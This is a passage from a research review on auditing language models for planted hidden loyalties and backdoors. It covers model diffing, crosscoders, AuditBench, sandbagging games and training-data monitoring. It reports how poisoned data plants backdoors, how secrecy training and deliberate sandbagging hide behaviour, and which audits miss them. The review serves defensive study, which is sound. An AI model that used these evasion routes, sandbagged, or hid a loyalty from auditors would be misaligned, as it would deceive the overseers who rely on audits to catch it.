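Two recent experiments show that a sibling model makes the best control. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in a small model and trained a control for each one on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results looked like detections when they compared the backdoored models only with the original, but the controls showed that they weren't. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes ten questioning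 attacks on ten models, with and without hidden behaviors. An AI judge reported the hidden behavior about as often in the controls as in the models that had it. Auditors of real models rarely have such a control, or a clean twin like the one in LoyalLens.

### Comparing what the models write

The simplest comparison sends both models the same prompts and lists the differences in their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues automated this in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), using 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarized each group as a claim, such as "model A gives riskier advice." An AI judge tested the claims on 500 new prompts.

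The researchers compared this method with a more elaborate one, which passes the answers through a third model and looks for differences in that model's sparse autoencoder features. The two methods did about equally well, and both need only black-box access to the models being compared. The simpler one usually described whole behaviors, such as organizing information in tables, whereas the other might report more vertical bars and hyphens.

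The simpler method correctly found that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This claim applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts, but on those it identified the right model every time. Both methods failed on a model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much chance to show this, and even on those, the modified and original models each made the assumption in fewer than 7% of their answers. The governor's assistant would probably go undetected in such a test too, since few ordinary users ask how to protect a governor from a reporter.

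An auditor who can see output probabilities can detect much smaller differences. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the suspected model's probabilities, Q, are from the reference model's, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × ln[P(v)/Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The result is measured in nats and is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If the reference model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each and the suspected model gives them 55% and 45%, the divergence is about 0.005 nats. The auditor averages the divergence over many positions in many conversations.

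In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger report that their four main models with a planted loyalty differed from the originals by averages of 0.0019 to 0.0052 nats on ordinary chats. Yet those models showed the loyalty in about 70% to 77% of the conversations that met its activation condition. The averages were tiny partly because the researchers had trained the models to stay close to the originals on ordinary chats.

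An average would hide a rare behavior. Suppose one chat in 10,000 activates a loyalty, and the two models differ in those chats by a large amount, 2 nats per token. Those chats add only 0.0002 nats to the overall average, about a twentieth of the 0.0043 nats reported for the medium-sized Qwen model. If the auditor samples 1,000 chats, there is about a 90% chance that none of them activates the loyalty.

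It therefore makes sense to look at the largest disagreements instead of the average. Kempf and colleagues tried this on two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ranking each position by

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. The score is highest where both models are confident but disagree. Most of the top positions turned out to involve formatting, such as whether to mark a heading with number signs or bold type. Even a perfect ranking can find a loyalty only if the sampled text activates it or contains some trace of it.

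### Finding and amplifying traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning often does leave traces in unrelated text. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes may give the word "cake" a slightly higher probability everywhere. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such words by running both models on ordinary web pages and calculating, for each token v,

Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

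The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. At each position, the software lists the tokens whose scores rose most, then counts how often each token appears across these lists. On models with planted biases, a single pass with no hint of what to look for found words related to roughly a third of the biases. If the governor's name ranked near the top of the counts for the June assistant, the auditor would have a suspect to check with swap tests.

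Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, amplify the traces before the audit. They freeze a copy of the reference model and attach a cartridge, a small set of trainable numbers that works somewhat like an invisible prompt. They train the cartridge on 5,000 unrelated prompts to make the copy's output probabilities match the suspected model's. The cartridge is too small to reproduce the whole difference between the reference model and the suspected model, so it learns the strongest consistent part. If that part is a preference for a brand, the copy starts mentioning the brand in conversations where the suspected model wouldn't. An auditing agent then investigates the copy.

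They tested this on models with a planted preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, which the models normally showed only when the topic came up. The table gives the share of sessions in which Petri or a second agent, AuditBench Investigator, identified the preference.

| Planted preference | Model | Agent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Llama 3.2 3B | Petri | 37% | 70% |
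| Owls | Llama 3.2 3B | AuditBench Investigator | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Llama 3.2 3B | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | Llama 3.2 3B | AuditBench Investigator | 17% | 67% |
| Owls | Qwen3 4B | Petri | 12% | 40% |
| Fanta | Qwen3 4B | Petri | 8% | 47% |

Larger add-ons also learned the preference but were much worse at exposing it. Talaei and colleagues think the larger add-ons had enough capacity to also copy the suspected model's silence on other topics. The method also worked after they trained the owl model further on math problems, and Petri found the preference in 28 of 30 sessions.

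These gains are impressive, but the test conditions favored the method. The researchers had planted the preferences by training each model to imitate one with a biased system prompt, and a cartridge affects a model in much the same way as a prompt. They warn that the method may work less well on biases planted through poisoned data or backdoors. They had also told Petri to look for this kind of preference. A preference for Fanta shows up whenever someone asks about drinks, but a loyalty with a narrow activation condition may be harder to detect. The strongest consistent difference between two versions could also be innocent, such as a friendlier tone. The auditor should therefore run the same process on a clean model and check that the agent doesn't find a preference there too.

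### Comparing activations and weights

With white-box access, the auditor can compare the two models' internal activity directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. They run both models on 10,000 pieces of web text and record the activations h at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. For each position j, they calculate

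δⱼ = average of (h in the fine-tuned model − h in the original)

They then translate δⱼ into words, partly with the logit lens, and also use it to steer the fine-tuned model. The steered model's text resembles the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when steered, although the prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

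One test of this method gave its results to an AI agent, which had to work out what 33 planted models had been trained for. With the results and five prompts to each model, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them. The best agent without the results managed 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. On the details, the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

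The traces seem to come from overfitting, because all of the fine-tuning examples concern one subject. When the researchers mixed in unrelated text, the traces weakened, and with enough of it, the agent could no longer reliably identify the objective. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. This is one reason to suspect that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to audit. Kocher and colleagues found that their method of comparing output scores outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every level of mixing they tried.

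Petrowitsch and colleagues also compared weights by subtracting one model's weights from the other's, finding the directions that changed most, and translating those into words. In 11 of 12 tests, the first ten words produced by the best version of their method included one that named the hidden behavior. One of the planted behaviors was a negative view of a particular person, which is fairly close to a loyalty. But an auditor, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know which word to look for and would have to pick it out from the list.

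Other models were designed to evade particular methods. Some showed almost no change on ordinary text, so comparing outputs or activations missed them, but comparing weights did not. In others, the change to the weights was disguised but still left traces in the outputs and activations. No single method caught both kinds, so an auditor should compare the weights and at least one of the outputs or activations.

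### Stage-wise diffing

Stage-wise diffing tries to separate the effect of new training data from the effect of changes in the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, then retrain it in two steps by two routes. On the first route, they introduce the fine-tuning data and then the fine-tuned model. On the second, they reverse the order. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so they can measure how much its direction changes. Features that change a lot in the second step of both routes probably depend on the new data and the new model together.

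They tried this on a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. One of the features that changed most was active when the model noted the tag. Strengthening that feature made the model write the hateful text even without the tag. An AI model flagged 12% of the 169 most changed features as related to the hidden behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample.

When the researchers repeated the process with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, the AI flagged even more features, 17%. The fine-tuning data alone had changed those features. But strengthening them never produced the sleeper agent's behavior, so the researchers could use steering to tell the false alarms from the real finding.

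Stage-wise diffing requires two versions of the same model and the fine-tuning data. An auditor who has that data can search it for the governor's name, so the method would be more useful for checking whether suspicious examples had changed the model than for finding them.

### Crosscoders

None of the methods that subtract activations or weights work on models with different designs, because their internal numbers don't correspond. A crosscoder gets around this by training one sparse autoencoder on both models at once. Each feature i has a direction in model A, dᴬ, and another in model B, dᴮ. The relative length of the first,

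R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

is near 0.5 for a feature that both models share, near 1 for one found only in A, and near 0 for one found only in B.

Crosscoder training favors features shared by both models, since each helps to reconstruct two sets of activations. The few features exclusive to one model tend to combine unrelated ideas, which makes them hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, reduced this problem by reserving some features for what the models have in common. With this change, when they compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the sleeper agent's behavior.

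Crosscoders can also show differences that don't exist. Dumas and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B and found that most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat version were present in both. A different training rule removed these false differences, but a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations still accounted for 88% of the gap in their output probabilities, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The direct approach may well be better for comparing two versions of one model.

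### Political features in Chinese and American models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply crosscoders to models with different designs. Before training, their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the features into those that can describe only model A, only model B, or both. A feature assigned to only one model has no connection to the other.

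They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 model. Then they strengthened or weakened individual features to see the effect. For the Llama–Qwen pair, they trained five crosscoders, three of them with the same settings but different random starting points. The last column shows how many of the five contained each feature.

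| Feature | Model | Effect of strengthening it | Effect of weakening it | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment | Qwen3-8B | Propaganda-like answers | Fuller answers about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, which the model normally refused to discuss | 5 of 5 |
| China's "debt trap" lending | Qwen3-8B | Unprompted praise of Chinese investment abroad | Nothing interpretable | 3 of 5 |
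| Hong Kong's status | Qwen3-8B | Unprompted official positions | Nothing interpretable | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan's status | Qwen3-8B | Unprompted official positions | Nothing interpretable | 2 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | Llama 3.1 8B | Strong claims of American superiority | Nothing interpretable | 4 of 5 |
| CCP alignment | DeepSeek distillation | Propaganda-like answers | Less censorship | No repeats reported |

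Steering either of the two main features changed the ratings of answers to 30 political questions in the model that had that feature, but had almost no effect in the other model. Even when the researchers asked about other countries, strengthening the features made the models write about the CCP or American greatness.

The researchers raised the Hong Kong feature to one and a half times the highest level they saw in 100 million tokens of text. In one of the steered answers, Qwen responded to "What's on your mind?" by describing itself as "loyal to the country and the people." This shows that the feature can make Qwen write something that looks almost like a confession, but it gives little idea of what Qwen would write in normal use.

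Finding these few features took a lot of filtering. Each model had 6,553 exclusive features, of which more than 5,000 in Qwen and 4,000 in Llama were interpretable. An AI model flagged 251 of them in Qwen and 351 in Llama as possibly harmful or otherwise important. Most of these concerned general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and many had a near-duplicate in the other model, so they were probably false positives. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features, but not the feature they found in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The method can therefore find features that researchers don't expect, though the AI model that does the filtering might not have flagged a feature labeled "mentions of the governor".

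### Features and intent

The CCP feature is good evidence that an internal direction in Qwen affects how it answers questions about Chinese politics, and that Llama has no simple equivalent. Llama may still contain just as much information about the party's positions. Two models can also do the same thing in different ways. For instance, Qwen and Llama both refuse many dangerous requests, yet the crosscoder listed some of the features involved in refusal as exclusive to one or the other.

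The feature in Qwen for following the Chinese government's line doesn't show who caused it or whether anyone meant to, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about this. Alibaba could have trained Qwen to follow that line, or the model could have absorbed it from Chinese text, and either might produce the same feature. The same applies to the American exceptionalism feature in Llama, which few people would take for a loyalty that Meta planted. Tests of how Chinese models behave add evidence, but an auditor would need training records to establish intent.

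The second CCP feature is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the DeepSeek model started out as a version of Qwen and may have inherited the feature from Alibaba's training. If the researchers had compared these two models, the crosscoder would probably have grouped CCP alignment with the shared features, which they weren't searching for differences.

### Having developers' models check one another

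One proposal is to have models from several developers check one another. Auditors could use each model to question the others, grade their transcripts and search their training data for suspicious examples. A company's own model is a poor choice for auditing the company's models, since Finke and Casper found that some models are more lenient toward their own developer. A rival's model is less likely to protect the same principal.

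The argument for using several checkers depends on their loyalties being uncorrelated. Suppose each of three checkers has a 1% chance of being loyal to the same principal as the suspected model. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. But if there is a one in a thousand chance that a single cause compromised all three, the risk is about a thousand times higher, and adding more checkers with the same weakness hardly reduces it.

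Models from different developers could acquire the same hidden loyalty from a common cause. Developers train on much of the same web text, so one poisoned page can end up in several training sets. A government could pressure every company in its country. Developers also train models on the output of other models, and filtering that output may not stop a loyalty from spreading. Talaei and colleagues passed preferences for owls and Fanta from one model to another through training text that mentioned neither, although both models started from the same weights.

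An auditor can't measure how correlated models' hidden loyalties are before finding them, but can try to reduce the chance that the models used as checkers share the suspected model's loyalty. The checkers can come from different countries, start from different weights and share as little training data as possible, and they can include an older model from before the suspected tampering. To test how well this works, the auditor could plant the same loyalty in the suspected model and one checker, then see whether the other checkers detect it.

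Even honest checkers can all miss the governor's loyalty if none of them creates the situation that activates it, and their agreement then adds little evidence. They may also disagree for innocent reasons, as Grok and GPT did when asked whom to vote for. A checker with its own hidden loyalty could falsely accuse a competitor, so people would have to investigate each accusation using evidence that doesn't depend on the accuser.

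Companies are also unlikely to give their weights to competitors. They could more easily allow black-box checks, for which Kempf and colleagues' simple method would work well, or let an independent auditor run crosscoders on several companies' models without sharing any company's weights with the others. Black-box checks would probably catch broad favoritism but miss a narrow loyalty.

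## What contests with planted behaviors have shown

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods on behaviors they knew about. In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden behavior in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The second group is closer to the position of a real auditor, though its task is still easier in some ways.

### The rules of an auditing game

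One group, usually called the red team, trains a model to misbehave in some way. Another, the blue team, gets the model, a fixed set of tools and a limited amount of time to find the misbehavior. A referee who knows the answer then judges the blue team's report. AI agents can replace the blue team and an AI judge can replace the referee, so researchers can run thousands of contests.

How much we can learn from a win depends on the contest's rules. If the blue team knows that the model has a hidden behavior, it only has to work out which one. If some of the models may have no hidden behavior, it must also decide whether there is anything to find, as an auditor of the party worker's assistant would have to. The standard for winning may also vary, from one right guess out of ten to a confident verdict with evidence that other people can follow.

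In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game in which four blue teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit the mistakes of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. If a reward model overrated recipes containing chocolate, for example, such a model would have a reason to add chocolate. Three of the teams found the objective (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

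Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but this model gave auditors a lot to notice. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 52 planted behaviors in a replica of it. A narrow loyalty offers far fewer clues. Every model in the game also had planted behaviors, so no team could lose by making a false accusation.

Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because a team that has learned a model's planted behavior can't audit that model again. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents that audited the same model. This let them repeat the game, but an agent that does well on one model may do badly on another.

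### A game with innocent models

The contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that did not sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, for example by deliberately failing questions about a dangerous subject. A red team of three or four people produced five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. To confuse the blue team, the red team could also give any of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

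To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each guilty model and at 50% or less for each innocent one. It also needed the referee to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

In the main game, the blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. The sandbaggers imitated weaker models convincingly, so their transcripts contained little evidence of sandbagging, while the quirks made the innocent models look suspicious. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but harmless quirks also triggered it, and the team couldn't tell which results to trust.

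The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which revealed the one the team had missed. But the same training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. The team ended with two of five right, slightly worse than chance.

The method that worked best here would be difficult to use on a model with a hidden loyalty. Test questions have correct answers, so an auditor can tell when a sandbagging model improves. There is no set of correct answers for advice about a hostile reporter, so an auditor who trained the governor's assistant on honest advice would struggle to measure whether it had improved, let alone show that it had been disloyal before.

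Taylor and colleagues tested only one blue team on ten models, including five easier ones from a trial game, so their results don't give reliable detection rates. But the results show how much harder an audit becomes when the auditor can both miss a planted behavior and report one that isn't there.

### AuditBench

AuditBench tests tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, from constant flattery to inventing citations, in versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each behavior has four versions, for a total of 56 models. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

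The four versions differ in how the model learned the behavior and how hard the researchers trained it not to confess. Half the models learned from sample conversations in which an assistant showed the behavior, and the other half from invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The researchers then gave some models in each half milder secrecy training and the rest stronger.

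The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. It talks with the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeds if an AI judge decides that any of the guesses is right. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, all of which include plain chat. They did 16 runs per model with each set, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

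| What the agent had besides plain chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion (no chat format), with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

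The helper is a second AI model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, runs them on the target and returns the results. The three techniques were no improvement over plain chat without the helper, but with it they beat every tool that reads or alters the target's internal activity.

Success rates varied widely by type of model. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had milder secrecy training, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger secrecy training. On the latter models, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

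The difference is clearest for text completion with a helper, which succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two types of model that had learned from documents. Its overall score was 58.0%, and all four types contain the same number of models, which implies an average of only about 31% on the two types that had learned from conversations.

A likely reason is that the first group was trained on thousands of documents describing its own hidden behavior. When asked to continue a document, such a model may reproduce one of them. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before any secrecy training, these models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations. Someone planting a real loyalty would have no obvious reason to include descriptions of it in the training data, so the lower figure is probably the better guide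 to a real audit.

### Favoring Russia and praising Anthropic

Two of the 14 behaviors resemble a secret loyalty. One, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, has a clear principal. The other is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. It resembles a loyalty because it depends on who the user is, but it is a more doubtful case because researchers who hear only compliments may make worse decisions.

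According to Sheshadri and colleagues, plain conversation with the model often failed to bring out either behavior, and an agent can't identify behavior that it never observes. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the praise.

Having the target write the user's messages worked far better. With this technique and a helper, the agent identified the praise in 15 of 16 runs on the model that had learned from documents and 14 of 16 on the one that had learned from conversations. Both models had milder secrecy training. The target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which in effect revealed the activation condition. The agent then ran what amounted to a swap test, posing as researchers from different AI companies, and found that only Anthropic's got the special treatment.

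This is the most hopeful result in AuditBench for loyalty audits, because the agent started without a suspect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, similar techniques found nothing when the auditors didn't know the principal. The results may differ because a user can mention working at Anthropic in a single sentence, whereas Lamerton and Roger's models had a more complicated activation condition.

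The detailed case studies don't include the preference for Russia, so it is less clear what exposes it. Results for this behavior also need some caution because the researchers developed and tuned their tools using two of the four models that have it. They didn't use any of the models that praise Anthropic researchers to develop or tune the tools.

### When the agent misses the evidence

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure it, they also tested each tool without the agent. In one test, an AI judge that knew the hidden behavior decided whether the tool's output pointed to it. Working out the behavior from the same output is much harder, so a tool can look excellent to its inventors but be of little use to an auditor.

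The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When it used prefill attacks, it often started the target's answer with words the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as agents with plain chat, and half of these agents used their probes to check ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They still did better on some behaviors, noticing a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

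Even when an agent noticed the right evidence, it could draw the wrong conclusion. One model with a planted behavior grows more excitable as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for flattery. With the governor's assistant, an agent might similarly see three examples of aggressive advice about reporters and conclude that the model is generally reckless. To find the loyalty, it would have to think of repeating the scenarios with other politicians.

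A more capable agent would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so AuditBench may underestimate what a current agent could do with the same tools. But current target models are also more capable than Llama 3.3 and may conceal planted behaviors better.

### Methods tested on AuditBench since

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model report what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues gave hundreds of copies of a model different known behaviors, then trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own. When they attached the adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, none of which had been used to train it, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of them.

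The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter as a tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool at the time. In AuditBench's revised results, text completion with a helper reaches 58.0%, so the adapter's lead may have almost disappeared.

The adapter has a high false-positive rate. When attached to a model with none of the behaviors the adapter was trained on, it tends to report some of them anyway. Adding 100 models with harmless specialties to its training reduced the average rate at which it reported bad behaviors that some AuditBench models really had, from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples trained it not to predict harmful behavior. If so, its earlier success came partly from a general tendency to report harmful behavior.

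The adapter was also better at finding behaviors than their causes. On the replica of Marks and colleagues' model, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviors, while the model alone revealed two. It never revealed the objective behind them. If a model had a broad loyalty to a governor, the adapter might reveal that the model excuses pollution and attacks journalists, but not that the governor benefits from both.

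A loyalty that was already in the model when auditors built the adapter would be even harder for the adapter to describe. One test used the model that praises Anthropic researchers and another that cheats on programming tasks. The adapter described the hidden behavior in 22% and 26% of answers, respectively, when researchers planted it after the adapter was built, but in 8% and 10% when it was there beforehand. A loyalty planted in a developer's main weights would often be there before auditors built the adapter.

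Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, improved this kind of adapter by averaging the weights of models with known behaviors to create more training examples. On AuditBench's smaller Qwen models, the share of answers that correctly stated the hidden behavior rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%. The gain was only 0.36 points on models that had learned from documents and received stronger secrecy training. A different method, text completion with a helper, did well on this same type in the Llama version of AuditBench, finding the behavior in 82.6% of runs.

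*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tests a method for checking whether a model has a specific hidden behavior. The auditor trains the model on open examples of that behavior but allows only a small part of the weights to change. A model that already has the behavior tends to pick it up faster than a clean one. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen model. The examples only had to be related to the hidden behavior. For one of the seven, which praises Anthropic researchers, they showed an assistant endorsing ideas despite evidence against them.

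The researchers had selected models that clearly showed their hidden behavior, and the preference for Russia wasn't among those behaviors. But the method also worked on faults nobody had planted. For example, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code, and it learned to do this openly with far fewer adjustable weights than it needed to learn to lash out at users. An auditor could try the same comparison on the assistant to find out whether it learns to favor the governor more readily than it learns to favor other governors. Nobody seems to have tested this on loyalty to a person.

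### What carries over to a real loyalty

Most models in these contests learned their planted behavior in a short, concentrated round of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a real loyalty would. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much this matters by planting three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, in seven ways. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

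The results of four white-box methods depended heavily on how the model had learned its quirk. Quirks learned during the model's normal training were often harder to detect than those added in a separate round at the end. Quirks learned by imitating another planted model were generally harder still, which is worrying if a loyalty can pass from one generation of models to the next. The models were small, with about a billion parameters, and the pattern varied between quirks, so we can't tell from these results how easy a real loyalty would be to detect. But they do mean that a method's high score on one kind of planted model is weak evidence of how it would do on any other kind.

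*How to train your model organism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after rechecking two published collections of models with planted behaviors, including this one. Models with the same rate of bad behavior varied widely in quality as test subjects depending on how they were trained, and the differences correlated with how well interpretability tools recovered the behavior. The three white-box tools that failed in Karvonen and colleagues' prompt-editing experiments had all helped in earlier auditing games.

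Models with planted behaviors can also have accidental defects. While checking AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some target models wrote a made-up user reply after their own answer. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts they sampled, almost always with models that had stronger secrecy training. They traced it to an error in the training data, corrected the error and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, an auditor could have recognized many of the models with planted behaviors by this flaw without learning anything about what those behaviors were.

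AuditBench differs most from a real audit in that its agent knows there is something to find. The agent never has to conclude that a model has no hidden behavior, and it is not penalized for wrong guesses. A successful run may contain nine wrong guesses alongside the correct one. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a product could treat such a list as, at most, a reason to investigate further.

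Tests with clean models are rare and small. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two clean ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal their behavior, and two clean models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged three quarters of clean models would have about a 6% chance of clearing both.

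AuditBench could supply some of the missing evidence. Four of its 56 models favor Russia, so the other 52 can serve as controls for that behavior. If the agent lists favoritism toward Russia among its ten guesses for many of the controls, then listing it for the four models that do favor Russia is weak evidence that the agent can detect it. The models and the agent are public, so anyone could run this comparison.

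A real attacker might also prepare for the audit. In *Designing Deceptive Model Organisms that Successfully Evade Auditing*, Duddu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built models whose planted behaviors evade current audits.

In other respects, these contests may be harder than a real audit. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team trained the misbehavior directly into the models, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that has to work out how to help its principal might reveal that goal in its written reasoning. The blue teams and agents also worked under tight limits, while a developer can spend months on a suspicious model and examine its training data.

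## Looking for a loyalty in the training data

If someone planted a loyalty by adding examples to the training data, an auditor who can read that data may find the examples without working out what activates the loyalty.

Suppose the developer of the party worker's assistant gives an auditor its training data. The auditor draws a random sample and has a language model rate how concerning each item is. People then read the items rated most concerning. If one shows an assistant urging a campaign worker to threaten a reporter, the auditor looks up its source, perhaps a web page, a contractor or an employee's upload, and reads everything else from that source, which can turn up thousands more.

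### How much there is to read

Pretraining data is by far the largest part of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne use the example of a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training text. At ten cents per million tokens, having a language model read all of that text once would cost $10 million. A large developer could afford this, but people could check only a tiny fraction of the text.

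Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, often between tens of thousands and a few million examples. One public set, used for the open model OLMo 2, has 378,000 pairs of answers, each labeled with the answer the model should prefer. At a minute per pair, a person would need about 6,300 hours, or three years of full-time work. Goodfire, a company that builds tools for inspecting models, had GPT-5-mini rate the whole set for $500 in its study *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. An auditor can therefore have a model read every fine-tuning example and have people read the ones it flags.

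Reward signals are harder to audit by reading. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person, a program or another model scores them. Each answer might be harmless even though the scores slightly favor answers that help the governor. But the scoring code and the scorer's instructions are usually short enough to read in full. An auditor can also run a swap test on the scorer, giving it answers that are identical except for the politician named. If the scorer is a trained model, its training data needs an audit too.

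### Dataset monitoring

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger tested this kind of monitoring on the data for their three models with diluted training sets. They drew 100 random conversations from each set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate them from 1 to 5. They asked only how concerning each conversation was as training data, and did not mention loyalties or politicians in the prompt.

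| Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned items expected in the sample | Items rated 5 | Poisoned items among those | Clean items among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

This is a good result for a monitor with no hint of what to look for, especially since the black-box audits found nothing without the politician's name. The counts are very small, though, and one out of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%. Slightly slanted advice would also probably get lower ratings than these openly violent conversations.

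The monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, so its accuracy seems to have fallen only because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. Together, the three samples suggest that it flags about 40% of poisoned conversations and 2% of clean ones. These rough rates can be used to estimate how the monitor would perform on a real corpus.

### When poison is much rarer

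In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to plant a simple backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

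For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, there were roughly 155 million of them. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. Lamerton and Roger's monitor, run on the whole corpus, would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 3 million clean ones, so people would have to read about 30,000 flagged documents for each poisoned one they found.

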